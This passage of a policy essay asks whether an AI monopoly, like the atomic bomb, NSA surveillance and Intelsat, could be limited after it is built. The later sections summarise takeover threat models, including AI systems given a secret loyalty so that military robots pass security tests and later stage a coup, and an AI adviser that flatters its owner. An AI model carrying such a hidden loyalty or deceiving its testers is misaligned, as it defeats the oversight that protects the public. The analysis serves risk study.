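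Treisman made these judgements himself from historical accounts. He studied only episodes that ended in democratisation, so he can't say how often rulers who made similar mistakes stayed in power. A mistake does little harm to a ruler unless somebody can exploit it. Pinochet's referendum mattered because the opposition could campaign and count votes, and because other members of his junta would not help him overturn the result.

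The tests of the revolt theory that Treisman summarises give it mixed support. One study of 348 extensions of the vote found that they were more frequent after unrest. Another examined 16 Western countries and found significant evidence in only two that fear of revolution had prompted reform, with ambiguous support in three more. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences is more favourable to the theory, citing strong evidence that democratic reforms tend to follow temporary economic slumps and mass protest. These findings are compatible, because a slump and a large protest can bring down a government that never meant to concede anything. Unrest probably helped produce many democracies, but rulers seem to have made the careful bargain described by the theory much less often.

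### Taiwan and South Korea: conceding while still able to win

Taiwan and South Korea are the best cases for building the state first. Both had capable administrations and fast-growing economies under authoritarian rule, and in both the ruling party agreed to free elections and then won the first ones. The political scientists Dan Slater and Joseph Wong argue in *The Strength to Concede* (2013) that a strong ruling party may allow democracy because it expects to do well and the country to remain stable. Such a party can campaign on its record of economic growth, and it has offices and members throughout the country.

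Slater and Wong think the ruling party also needs some warning that its strength has begun to decline. At its peak it sees no reason to change, and if it waits too long it can no longer expect to win elections. The best time to concede is therefore soon after the peak.

Suppose holding office is worth 100 to a ruling party and being the main opposition is worth 20. If the party holds on by force, repression reduces the value of office to 70, and there is a 20 per cent chance that the party is overthrown and left with nothing. Holding on therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 70 = 56. If the party has a 60 per cent chance of winning free elections, allowing them is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68, so it allows them. If its chance of winning is only 40 per cent, allowing them is worth 52, so it holds on.

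A ruling party that expects to win free elections may still refuse to hold them if it can keep power by repression with little loss or risk. Suppose keeping power is worth 100 to the party, repression reduces that by only 5, and the chance of overthrow is 2 per cent. Holding on is then worth about 93, which is slightly better than free elections that the party has a 90 per cent chance of winning.

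For decades, repression made it fairly safe for Taiwan's Nationalist Party to hold on to power. Its troops killed thousands of people suppressing an uprising in 1947, and under martial law its military courts imprisoned or executed suspected opponents. In 1979, after a human rights rally in Kaohsiung ended in clashes with the police, the party jailed much of the opposition's leadership.

By then the party was under more pressure. The United States, which Taiwan relied on for weapons, switched its diplomatic recognition to Beijing in 1979. American criticism grew after gangsters working for Taiwanese military intelligence murdered a government critic in California in 1984. In 1986, activists illegally founded an opposition party. President Chiang Ching-kuo decided not to arrest them, and he lifted martial law in 1987. Student protesters demanded faster reform in 1990. The Nationalists won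 the first full legislative election in 1992 and the first direct presidential election in 1996, and they gave up the presidency peacefully after losing the 2000 election.

Slater and Wong's explanation fits Taiwan well, because the ruling party made its main concessions while it was still likely to win. It knew roughly how popular it was from years of local elections and from the elections for some national legislative seats that began in 1969. A party that had postponed all elections until the state was ready would have had much less reason to be confident.

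South Korea fits this pattern less well. In January 1987 the police tortured a student to death. In April President Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had seized power after an earlier dictator's assassination, refused to let voters choose his successor directly. In June hundreds of thousands of people protested, including many office workers. The American government warned Chun not to use the army, and Seoul was due to host the Olympic Games the following year. On 29 June Roh Tae-woo, Chun's chosen successor, accepted direct elections.

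Roh won that December with about 37 per cent of the vote because the two main opposition candidates split a larger combined share. He may have foreseen this, in which case his concession was partly a shrewd bet. But he made it after almost three weeks of protests that the government could have stopped only with soldiers. The threat of further unrest and South Korea's dependence on American protection explain the timing at least as well as confidence does.

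Roh's later life also shows why rulers hesitate to give up power. By the end of 1995 he and Chun were in prison, and the next year a court convicted them over the coup of 1979 and the killings in Gwangju. President Kim Young-sam pardoned them in 1997. A dictator watching this had good reason to doubt any promise that he could retire safely.

Acemoglu and Robinson offer an explanation for why South Korea and Taiwan took so long. When China became communist, both governments feared revolts in the countryside, so they gave land to poor farmers. South Korea redistributed about half of its farmland and Taiwan about a quarter. In terms of the revolt example, redistribution raised citizens' income under elite rule, which made a revolt less attractive. It benefited the farmers, and it probably also helped the two governments do without free national elections for decades.

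### Singapore and China

Slater and Wong's argument should hold most easily in Singapore. It has one of the world's most capable states, and the People's Action Party has governed since 1959. In 2025 the party won about 66 per cent of the vote and 87 of the 97 elected seats, and it could very probably win under fairer rules. Yet it has kept laws that restrict protest and the press, and its leaders have won defamation suits that bankrupted opposition politicians. Like the party in the example where repression is easy, it has little to gain by changing the rules, because it faces no serious threat of revolt and already wins under them.

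Singapore's government faces some limits. Votes are secret, the opposition holds seats, and investors could leave if the courts stopped enforcing contracts. Much as the king needed to keep the merchant in London, the government needs to keep investors, which may explain why commercial law has been so reliable while political rights have lagged.

China's Communist Party has a longer record of refusing limits. In 1989 it sent the army against protesters in Beijing, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. By Slater and Wong's reasoning, the party was then too weak to expect to survive a political opening. It has since become far richer and stronger but still has not conceded one, and in 2018 it abolished the president's two-term limit. It has never faced a rival party in a national election, so its leaders can only guess how they would do. Like the emperors before it, the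 party has suppressed organisations that might limit it, including independent unions and churches.

Taiwan and Singapore both had strong states and ruling parties that could expect to win, so neither feature can explain why only Taiwan's rulers gave up their protection from defeat. Taiwan's rulers also faced an organised opposition and depended on a foreign ally that was losing patience with them. Consolidating power tends to weaken such pressures, because a ruler with his own revenue needs taxpayers' consent less and one with a loyal army has less reason to fear a revolt. Consolidation can make a party more confident of winning elections, but only if the party keeps holding them, and Singapore's party has been confident for decades without giving up its protection. The rulers of England, Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea accepted limits because they depended on others, faced threats they could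 not safely ignore, or expected to win under the new rules, not because they had consolidated power first. Huntington's examples of kings had already suggested this.

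## Powers that constitutional states built first and limited later

When President Roosevelt approved the atomic bomb project in January 1942, he already had to answer to voters, courts and a Congress that controlled his budget. Few of the kings and generals who built early states were that constrained. An AI authority in Washington would likewise start as a new, concentrated and partly secret power in a country that already limits its rulers.

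The commitment problem is less severe in such a country, because Congress, judges and voters may be able to restrain a president whether or not he keeps his promises. But they have to find out what he is doing while they can still stop him.

Three powers of this kind are the atomic bomb, National Security Agency (NSA) surveillance, and Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought cites in proposing an interim AGI project. In each case, it matters who held the power, what checks existed at the start, how long the main limits took to arrive, and what forced them.

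### The atomic bomb

The Army ran the Manhattan Project under General Leslie Groves. By the end of the war the project had cost about $2.2 billion, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and very few members of Congress knew what the money was for. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's *Origins of the nuclear black budget* (2011), officials kept most of Congress uninformed because they expected leaks and because Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, feared that no appropriations committee would understand that the bomb was more than science fiction. Bush was probably right about the committee, but his reasoning would excuse hiding any expensive project that sounds implausible, as superintelligence does to many legislators.

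Under Secretary of War Patterson (1945) explained in a memo how the War Department funded the Manhattan Project. The department used money that Congress had appropriated for the Corps of Engineers and for speeding up war production. When it needed more, officials mentioned the project in general terms in secret sessions with a House subcommittee. In 1944 Congress authorised $800 million through an innocuous clause whose purpose only eight legislators knew, according to Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*.

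Congress therefore knew slightly more than Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo suggest, but the legislators who knew about the project did little to check it. According to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*, they told their colleagues that the spending was part of the war effort and beyond questioning. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war contracts, agreed in 1943 to leave the project alone. He got a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945.

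Information also leaked despite this secrecy. FAS's *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) reports more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. Later secret programmes still copied the project's hidden budgets and its practice of telling Congress as little as possible.

The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 made the atomic bomb project public, and limits followed within a year. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, about four and a half years after Roosevelt approved the project. The War Department also wanted a law, because its emergency powers and wartime funding would not last long in peacetime.

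The War Department's lawyers had a bill ready by October 1945. It would have allowed serving officers to run atomic energy and threatened scientists with heavy penalties for breaking secrecy. Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it through groups that formed what is now the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Brien McMahon wrote a rival bill for civilian control, and Truman backed it. Wiblin wants people to draft AI laws before the next shock. The 1945 case is a good reason to do so, because the officials who already held power wrote the first draft.

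The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic energy under a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. It also created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives, which the commission had to keep fully informed. But Congress gave the commission a great deal of power too. The government would own all material that could fuel a bomb, and information about making weapons would be secret as soon as it existed.

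Congress limited the other powers over the bomb but never the most dangerous one, the president's power to use it. Eighty years later, he can still order a nuclear attack without the agreement of Congress, a court or his own cabinet. One argument for this is that a president might have only minutes to respond to incoming missiles.

### How the overseers became promoters

The joint committee had more power than most congressional committees. It handled nearly all atomic legislation, and its members saw secrets that their colleagues could not. They generally used this position to push for more atomic energy. McMahon lobbied Truman to build the hydrogen bomb, and other members pressed the commission to build power reactors faster. In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and made the commission responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety.

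These two duties soon conflicted. In 1956 the commission's own safety advisers found too little evidence that a reactor planned near Detroit would be safe. The commission withheld their report from the public and approved construction anyway. (Part of the reactor's fuel melted in 1966, though nobody was hurt.)

Critics charged, mostly fairly, that the overseers had become promoters, but the joint committee did sometimes object. Some of its members were furious about the Detroit reactor, and in 1957 Congress required the advisers to publish their safety reports. The same law also promoted the industry by limiting how much nuclear companies would have to pay after an accident.

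Pressure for a bigger change came mostly from outside this small circle. Environmental groups sued, and in 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission was not properly considering the environmental effects of the plants it licensed. The 1973 oil crisis also made the White House want a single agency for energy research. In 1974 Congress abolished the commission, assigning safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and moving research and weapons to a separate agency. Congress abolished the joint committee three years later.

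The United States passed its first atomic energy law in 1946 but did not create a nuclear regulator free of the duty to promote the industry until 1974, 28 years later. Congress had set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy almost immediately to oversee the program, but its members all worked closely with the people they oversaw, and few outsiders had the information to contradict them. The members of an AI committee might become just as close to the developers they oversee if they alone could see the most capable models.

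### The National Security Agency

Truman founded the NSA on 24 October 1952 with a top-secret directive, and no law set out what it could do. Frank Church's Senate committee investigated the agency in 1975 and 1976. According to its report, *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the agency's general counsel believed that no statute limited its interception of signals, and that the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, did not apply when the agency intercepted Americans' international messages for foreign intelligence.

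The agency inherited a programme called SHAMROCK. In August 1945 the Army had asked three telegraph companies for copies of foreign governments' telegrams. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal in peacetime. The companies agreed anyway, on condition that the attorney general protected them from lawsuits and the government tried to make the programme legal.

In 1947 the defence secretary assured the companies they would face no criminal liability, at least under the current administration. Officials repeated the assurance in 1949 and stressed that they could not bind future administrations. As far as the committee could find, the companies never asked again, and the programme ran until May 1975. By its later years, analysts were reviewing about 150,000 telegrams a month, and the NSA had access to almost every international telegram that Americans sent through two of the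 companies.

The NSA also kept watch lists of names to look for in the messages it intercepted. In the early 1960s these lists helped monitor travel to Cuba and protect the president. In October 1967 an Army general asked the agency whether foreign governments were influencing the peace and Black Power movements, and other agencies began to submit Americans' names. About 1,200 Americans appeared on the lists over the next six years, some 950 of them at the FBI's request. The committee found no evidence of significant foreign support for these movements.

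In 1969 the agency gave the programme a charter and a codename, MINARET. It marked as top secret every report that mentioned an American, left its own name off the reports and kept them out of its normal files. It also asked some agencies to destroy the reports or return them within two weeks, a precaution it did not take even with its most sensitive legitimate intelligence. Most of the intercepted messages were personal and harmless. The committee concluded that the agency was hiding its spying on Americans.

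A separate drugs programme suggests that a law might have ended the NSA's monitoring sooner. In 1970 the federal narcotics bureau wanted to listen to drug deals arranged from public telephones in New York but could not legally tap them. The NSA instead monitored the international lines that carried the calls, along with calls from cities across the country. The CIA began to help in late 1972 but withdrew in February 1973 after deciding that the work was law enforcement, which its founding statute forbade. The NSA, which had no such statute, continued until June.

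Congress limited the CIA's powers in the same 1947 law that created the agency, so limits need not come later. The CIA still broke the law by secretly opening Americans' mail for two decades, but the statute gave the agency's lawyers a rule to cite.

### Exposure, a law and a way round it

The Justice Department discovered the watch lists through an ordinary court procedure. In 1973 Henry Petersen, an assistant attorney general, asked the intelligence agencies whether they had used electronic surveillance in connection with a criminal prosecution, and he learned about the lists from their answers. The government dropped the charges in one case where the NSA had intercepted messages. Petersen and the attorney general told the NSA that the lists were legally questionable, and the agency's new director, who already had doubts, ended them.

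The public still knew almost nothing about the NSA. Snider, a lawyer on the Church Committee's staff, recalls in *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* that newspapers had published exposés of the CIA and FBI but none of the NSA. At the committee's first public hearing on the agency, in October 1975, Church said its name was "unknown to most Americans" (Church Committee, *Intelligence Activities*, 1975). The investigation began only after Watergate and a newspaper report on the CIA's domestic spying had made senators willing to look into the intelligence agencies.

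President Carter signed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act on 25 October 1978, 26 years after Truman's directive to create the NSA. The law generally required the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping people inside the United States for foreign intelligence. It also protected companies that obeyed such orders, which benefited both the companies and the executive. But the court sat in secret and normally heard only the government's side, and the law did not cover most of what the NSA collected abroad.

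In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass the court. The New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005. In 2008 Congress legalised much of it under looser court supervision. It also gave the telephone companies that had helped immunity from lawsuits, much like the protection the telegraph companies had asked for in 1945.

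The 1978 law still had some effect during those years. In 2004 senior Justice Department officials refused to certify part of the programme as legal and prepared to resign, and Bush changed it. But the court secretly approved some of the collection. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists documents showing that the agency was collecting records of millions of Americans' phone calls with the court's permission.

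Three months earlier, the director of national intelligence had told the Senate that the NSA did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who had asked the question, knew the answer was wrong but could not lawfully say so. Informing a few legislators was a weak check in 2013, as it had been in 1944.

In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that the law did not authorise the phone-records programme. The provision behind it expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed a new law that ended the bulk collection. The expiry date gave reformers leverage, because the government would lose those powers if Congress did nothing. The 2008 law also has an expiry date, but Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024 with its main powers intact.

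### Intelsat

Intelsat was never secret, and several governments had a say in it from the start. In 1962 Congress set up Comsat, a private company with some directors appointed by the president, to build a worldwide satellite system with foreign partners. The interim agreement of August 1964 made Comsat the system's manager and gave it the American vote.

The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave the United States 61.0 per cent of the votes and Britain, the next largest member, 8.4. Ordinary questions needed only a simple majority, so the United States could usually decide them alone. Fourteen important matters, such as the choice of satellite, required at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member had. The United States could block any of these decisions but needed allies to make them.

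Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States needed at least one European partner to reach the required 12.5. If members could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5, which those three could meet. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

New members could receive at most 17 per cent of the votes, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, which looks like an error, since a share of that size could have fallen to just below half.

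Forethought describes the promise to renegotiate as a concession made to get such favourable terms quickly. The agreement required a report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969 and a conference within three months after that. Members were to aim to have the new terms in force by 1 January 1970.

These dates applied to the talks and did not end American control. The interim agreement stayed in effect until a new one replaced it, so a failed negotiation would have left the United States in charge. COMSAT's *Accession, Supersession and Buy-Out Under the Definitive Arrangements* (1969), a draft from the American side, also complained that the agreement did not address several aspects of the transition. The United States still gave up control, even though the agreement had the weakness one would expect in an interim arrangement for AI.

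### Why the renegotiation worked

The United States had agreed to renegotiate partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink. According to Forethought, the United States cared most about early decisions, especially the type of satellite, and would accept less influence after making them. American officials wanted a system that reached poor countries and improved their country's standing against the Soviet Union, and they would have it by the time the lead shrank.

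The partners also controlled things that the United States needed. A worldwide system required ground stations on their territory, and the international body that allocated radio frequencies gave each country one vote. Forcing American control on other countries would also have spoiled the propaganda victory. Europe had less technical leverage, since it had no satellite launcher of its own until 1979, but everyone expected it to catch up.

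American negotiators gave away more than they had planned. *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American paper for the talks, proposed keeping Comsat as manager "at least for the present" and giving the assembly of members little importance. But by then Intelsat had about 69 members, and a negotiator interviewed for the COMSAT History Project recalled that they wanted an international organisation rather than one the United States dominated. The United States also wanted European help for the space programme after Apollo, and in a letter published by the State Department, an official tried to reconcile this with a strong Intelsat.

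The conference opened in February 1969, and members agreed on a text in May 1971, after Japan and Australia proposed a compromise. The new agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, three years late. According to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), entry into force required approval by members holding at least two-thirds of the votes under the old agreement. The United States held more than half of those votes, so it could have blocked the new agreement.

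Under the new terms, no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the board, however much it used the system. An important decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them, or all but three governors, however many votes they held. The United States could therefore no longer decide ordinary questions alone, and the others could overrule it unless it had at least three allies. Comsat also had to give up managing the system by 1979.

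This is an example of a dominant power keeping a promise to accept limits later. But sharing satellites that carried telephone calls and television was a modest concession. The armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications, so the United States did not have to put its most sensitive uses of the technology under foreign control. A country with a growing lead in AI would also have less reason to make the same trade, as Forethought acknowledges.

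### Comparing the three

| | Atomic energy | NSA | Intelsat |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who held the power** | The Army, then a civilian commission | An agency under the president | The United States, through Comsat |
| **Checks at the start** | A few informed legislators | Secret executive directives | Partners' votes and a duty to renegotiate |
| **Time to the main limits** | 4½ years to a law, then 28 to separate promotion from regulation | 26 years to a law | 8½ years |
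| **What forced them** | Public knowledge of the bomb and the need for a peacetime law | A court case, newspaper reports and a Senate inquiry | A treaty duty and partners it needed |
| **What stayed outside the limits** | The president's decision to use the bomb | Most surveillance abroad | Military satellites |

The limits came sooner where the people in charge needed something from others. The War Department needed a law and money from Congress, and the United States needed foreign ground stations. The NSA, by contrast, needed only a few companies to hand over copies of telegrams, which they did for thirty years. This fits the history of kings and parliaments.

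Publicity could explain the difference just as well. Everyone knew about the bomb after Hiroshima, and Intelsat was public from the beginning, while the NSA could read telegrams without the senders noticing. Three cases are too few to separate the effect of publicity from that of needing other people's help. An AI project that kept its best models to itself and relied on them for most of its work might be hard to limit for both reasons.

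The cases give little support to the idea that insisting on early limits would cause serious delay. Within two years of the first talks, Intelsat's members had negotiated voting rules and a duty to renegotiate, and the first satellite went up in 1965. Congress created the CIA and restricted it in the same law. The Manhattan Project is the best case for waiting, because Germany would have learned about the bomb from a public debate in 1942. But a small committee with the power to refuse funding could have met in secret.

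These examples don't show that constitutional governments always limit new powers eventually. All three were selected because limits did come, and all three involve the United States in roughly the same period. The FBI fits the pattern less well. J. Edgar Hoover led it and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in 1972, and Congress later considered a charter for it but never passed one.

Secrecy also distorts any such list, because historians can study only the programmes somebody exposed. If the prosecutions of the early 1970s had not led Petersen to ask about surveillance, or if Snowden had kept quiet, the NSA's record would look much better than it was. A larger study could cover every secret programme that the United States and other democracies have declassified, and measure how long each ran before anyone outside it could object. It would still underestimate the delay, because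 it would miss the programmes that have stayed hidden longest.

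## Whether an AI monopoly could be limited later

William III needed Parliament's taxes, Sweden's conservatives feared a revolution, and Taiwan's Nationalists relied on American weapons. A monopoly on advanced AI might remove all of these pressures if AI could do the work of taxpayers, officials and soldiers. We can't test this directly because no such monopoly exists, but we can examine what each pressure depended on and whether AI would change it. We assume here that the AI reliably obeys whoever controls it. If it doesn't, limiting the controller will not be enough to limit the AI.

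### A state that doesn't need taxpayers

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, give two reasons why states look after ordinary people. People pay taxes, so schools and courts that make them more productive also bring in revenue. People can also threaten a government's hold on power by voting or revolting. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove the first reason. In their account, companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off more senior staff, and some eventually run with no employees. Governments would get most of their money from AI companies and gain little from educating people.

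Drago and Laine compare this to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of the average government's revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine suggest watching for other countries' budgets to start resembling those of Norway and Saudi Arabia. They think AI would be worse than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to staff its army and ministries.

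But oil states have treated their people very differently from one another. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries earned slightly over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers decide how much welfare to provide based on the threats they see to their own survival. In the early 1970s Oman's sultan was fighting a Marxist-led rebellion in the south of the country.

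A ruler who doesn't need taxpayers may still worry about what his subjects could do. But Oman's oil let Sultan Qaboos buy his subjects' support without giving them control, and he kept absolute power until he died in 2020. People might live comfortably under an AI monopoly run like Oman, but its ruler would not have accepted limits.

Norway is the more encouraging case. It had parliamentary government from 1884 and discovered its first big oilfield in 1969, so voters could decide what to do with the money. Venezuela also had elected governments for decades while it depended on oil revenue, but it lost its democracy. Limits on government that exist before the money arrives can evidently survive it, though they may not.

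Merging the AI companies into one government-owned project would make this problem worse, because the government would collect the revenue itself instead of taxing companies that could bargain with it. If it taxed five companies, they would bargain for themselves, as Hungary's nobles did, but the government would at least have to listen to them.

"The Intelligence Curse" may also understate how much people without economic power can gain by voting. Retired people in rich democracies generally receive more from the state than they pay in tax, partly because they vote. But votes count only if somebody enforces the result, and so far human officials and soldiers have done that.

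### A state that doesn't need soldiers or officials

On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Protesters got in their way, and many of the soldiers carried out their orders half-heartedly. Within three hours, 190 legislators had reached the chamber and voted to end martial law. The court that removed Yoon from office the following April credited the protesters and the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

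Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), argue that advanced AI could let one person or a very small group seize power without such people's cooperation, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state or military commander could replace his staff with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty to him, so that military robots pass their security tests and later carry out a coup for him. Or a few people with sole access to superhuman AI could use its skill at weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking to build their power until they could take over.

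A monopoly would make the last of these much easier, because it would be the only source of access. It could also help with the other two. If every ministry and army unit bought its AI from one project, a single secret loyalty in that AI could affect all of them.

Soldiers may keep their influence longer than officials. Drago and Laine think capable robots are further off than AGI, and until robots can occupy a parliament building, a coup will usually need troops who might hesitate. AI could take over much office work sooner. Edward Snowden was able to expose the NSA's phone-records programme because the agency needed people like him to run its systems. An agency that used AI to run its systems and read what it collected would have fewer employees who could go to a journalist.

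### The franchise example with a weaker revolt

Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation for the spread of the vote works only if a revolt is worth attempting. In the earlier example, the country has an income of 100 a year, of which citizens get 30 under elite rule and 60 after a successful revolt. They can organise a revolt in one year out of five. Suppose a revolt can also fail, leaving citizens with 10.

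If the chance of success is p, a revolt is worth 60p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 50p, to the citizens. If p is below 40 per cent, that is less than the 30 they already get, so the elite can ignore them. The elite can raise the citizens' average income to 44 by handing over everything in dangerous years and nothing extra in the others. That is enough to prevent a revolt unless p is above 68 per cent, in which case the elite has to share power.

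In the last of the table's four cases, AI has also raised the country's income to 1,000, and the citizens would get 600 of that if they revolted successfully.

| | Human army | Partly automated army | Automated army | Automated army, income of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a revolt succeeds | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Citizens' income after success | 60 | 60 | 60 | 600 |
| **Average value of a revolt** | 55 | 35 | 15 | 69 |
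| Citizens' income under elite rule | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Highest average from payments in dangerous years | 44 | 44 | 44 | 224 |
| **What the elite does** | Shares power | Pays 55 in dangerous years | Concedes nothing | Pays 225 in dangerous years |

The first three cases support the worry about automated armies. The last case complicates it, because a 10 per cent chance of getting 600 is worth more to citizens than the 30 they have. The elite now has to pay them not to revolt, but it can easily afford to and still keeps all the power. It could safely concede nothing only if a revolt's chance of success were below about 3.4 per cent. It would have to share power if that chance were above about 36 per cent, compared with 68 per cent when the country was poorer.

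The bleak result therefore depends on assuming that a revolt would almost certainly fail, which depends on the machines obeying their controller against everyone else. The example never uses the assumption that citizens have stopped working. By itself, the wealth that AI creates gives citizens a stronger reason to revolt.

The citizens may not prefer the gamble, even though in the example it is worth 69 on average and the alternative is a certain 30. Most people would hesitate if they had a nine-in-ten chance of ending up with 10. Even if the citizens won, the captured machines might not work for them, which would make the prize much smaller than 600.

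The example also leaves out strikes, through which people's labour did matter politically. After a general strike in April 1893, Belgium's parliament gave the vote to all men over 25, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) cites van Noort's argument that factory employment favours democracy because it makes mass protest more likely and more costly to suppress. A government that could rely on AI for labour could outlast a general strike without making concessions.

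### The other reasons rulers gave way

Some ruling parties allowed free elections because they expected to win them. An AI monopoly could make its controllers popular by giving them a great deal of money to hand out. But it could also make repression easy and safe, and Singapore's ruling party shows that a government confident of winning may still keep the rules in its favour.

Treisman found that rulers' mistakes probably contributed to most of the democratisations he studied. A superhuman AI adviser might have warned Pinochet not to hold his referendum, or Argentina's junta not to invade the Falkland Islands. But dictators get bad advice partly because people are afraid to contradict them, and an AI trained to please its owner could also avoid contradicting him.

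Dependence on foreign suppliers looks like the limit most likely to survive. Making the most advanced AI chips currently requires machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and most of the factories that make these chips are in Taiwan. An American AI authority would need both for some years, so other governments could put pressure on it by threatening to cut off supply. They might lose this influence if AGI helped the United States build its own supply.

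A rival such as China would be much less useful for limiting an American AI project. The United States could press Taiwan's rulers to reform because it protected them. Beijing has no obvious reason to care whether the project answers to Congress, and fear of Beijing is one of the main arguments for letting the project move quickly.

### Losing control without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence the economy, culture and the state directly, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also have a less visible influence because all three depend on human workers, audiences and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think AI will erode this second kind of influence as it replaces people, and weaken the first kind too. The losses would reinforce one another. For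 instance, companies that earned their money from AI could shape the news and the laws, and those laws could then favour more automation. Eventually the loss might be irreversible in practice.

Voters' dependence on an AI authority is a problem for the sequencing argument even if the commitment problem can be solved. Suppose the head of the authority sincerely intends to give up power after ten years and holds an election on the promised day. By then, voters may depend on the authority's systems for their income, their news and their advice on how to vote. They would then have little independent power left to use, even though the head had kept the promise.

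One objection is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would notice what was happening and vote to stop it. They might, but a country that kept people in jobs AI could do more cheaply might fall behind one that did not, and its voters could decide that they were unwilling to accept this. It is also hard to know what evidence would count against the argument, since the early stages of gradual disempowerment would look much like ordinary automation. Drago and Laine's forecast is easier to check because government budgets are public.

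### A state too strong or too weak

Bullock and colleagues apply the narrow corridor to AGI, which they define as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They warn that AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side, towards a despotic state or one too weak to govern.

A state can regulate only what it can observe, and at present that takes a lot of people to watch camera footage and read tax returns. If AI could do this continuously, a government could enforce every rule against everyone, including rules that work only because officials use discretion. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's self-driving software, which learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Police often overlook this when people do it, but in 2022 it led to a recall of the software.

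Bullock and colleagues are also concerned about who makes decisions inside the government. Some agencies already have what scholars call a system-level bureaucracy, in which software handles routine cases and few officials deal with the public or use their own judgement. AGI could extend this to work that now needs experienced staff. Unless somebody deliberately builds in other people's input, they expect control to end up with very few people. This could happen through an efficient reorganisation, without a coup or a bad president.

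The opposite danger is that individuals and private groups get powerful AI before the government can use it well. They could use it to set up financial arrangements that no inspector can follow, invent false identities, manipulate elections or organise an insurgency. Billions of AI agents acting for their users might also produce more activity than officials could track.

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper, had already imagined this outcome in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In his scenario, AI accountants make everyone's taxes so complicated that audits collapse, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts and push disputes into private arbitration. People buy security from gated neighbourhoods and company-run cities that scan everyone who enters. By the 2040s the United States is close to a failed state with pockets of local order, and nobody can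 stop a group of engineers from switching on a superintelligence. Hammond concludes that the order in which AI's risks arrive matters, because weaker AI could destroy the institutions needed to deal with stronger AI.

Hammond's dates and details are guesses. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic has since shown that the American government can act faster than he expected, at least against a model that nobody has stolen or published.

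The best reason for some consolidation is that the state might otherwise become too weak to govern. Huntington's reason for putting authority first doesn't apply to Washington now, but it could if AI spread in the way Hammond describes. Citizens cannot rely on legal rights if the courts have stopped working, so dispersed AI could then be worse for them than a powerful central authority.

Preventing this would require tax offices, courts and police that can keep up with the people they deal with, and secure storage for the most dangerous models. It doesn't obviously require a single AI developer, and it gives no reason to delay limits. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, AI whose reasoning people can inspect, human officials working alongside AI, and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. They do not propose a monopoly. Their recommendations are reasonable,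 but a government already moving towards despotism could decline most of them.

Drago and Laine propose strengthening the world's defences against AI catastrophes to reduce the need for consolidation. They argue that this is worth doing anyway, and that it would remove the security threats that lead people to demand centralised control. Good defences would help against a private group with a dangerous model, though probably less against a government that controlled them.

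### What a democracy starts with

Supporters of an AI authority in Washington can reasonably argue that existing courts, elections and Congress's control of the budget would make the authority much easier to restrain than an early king was. The failure of martial law in South Korea supports their argument.

But many of these institutions work because people can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces those people, a judge may still issue an order, but the president will not need help from anyone in the executive who insists on obeying it. The advantage is therefore greatest before AI has replaced many of them, which is a reason to use it then.

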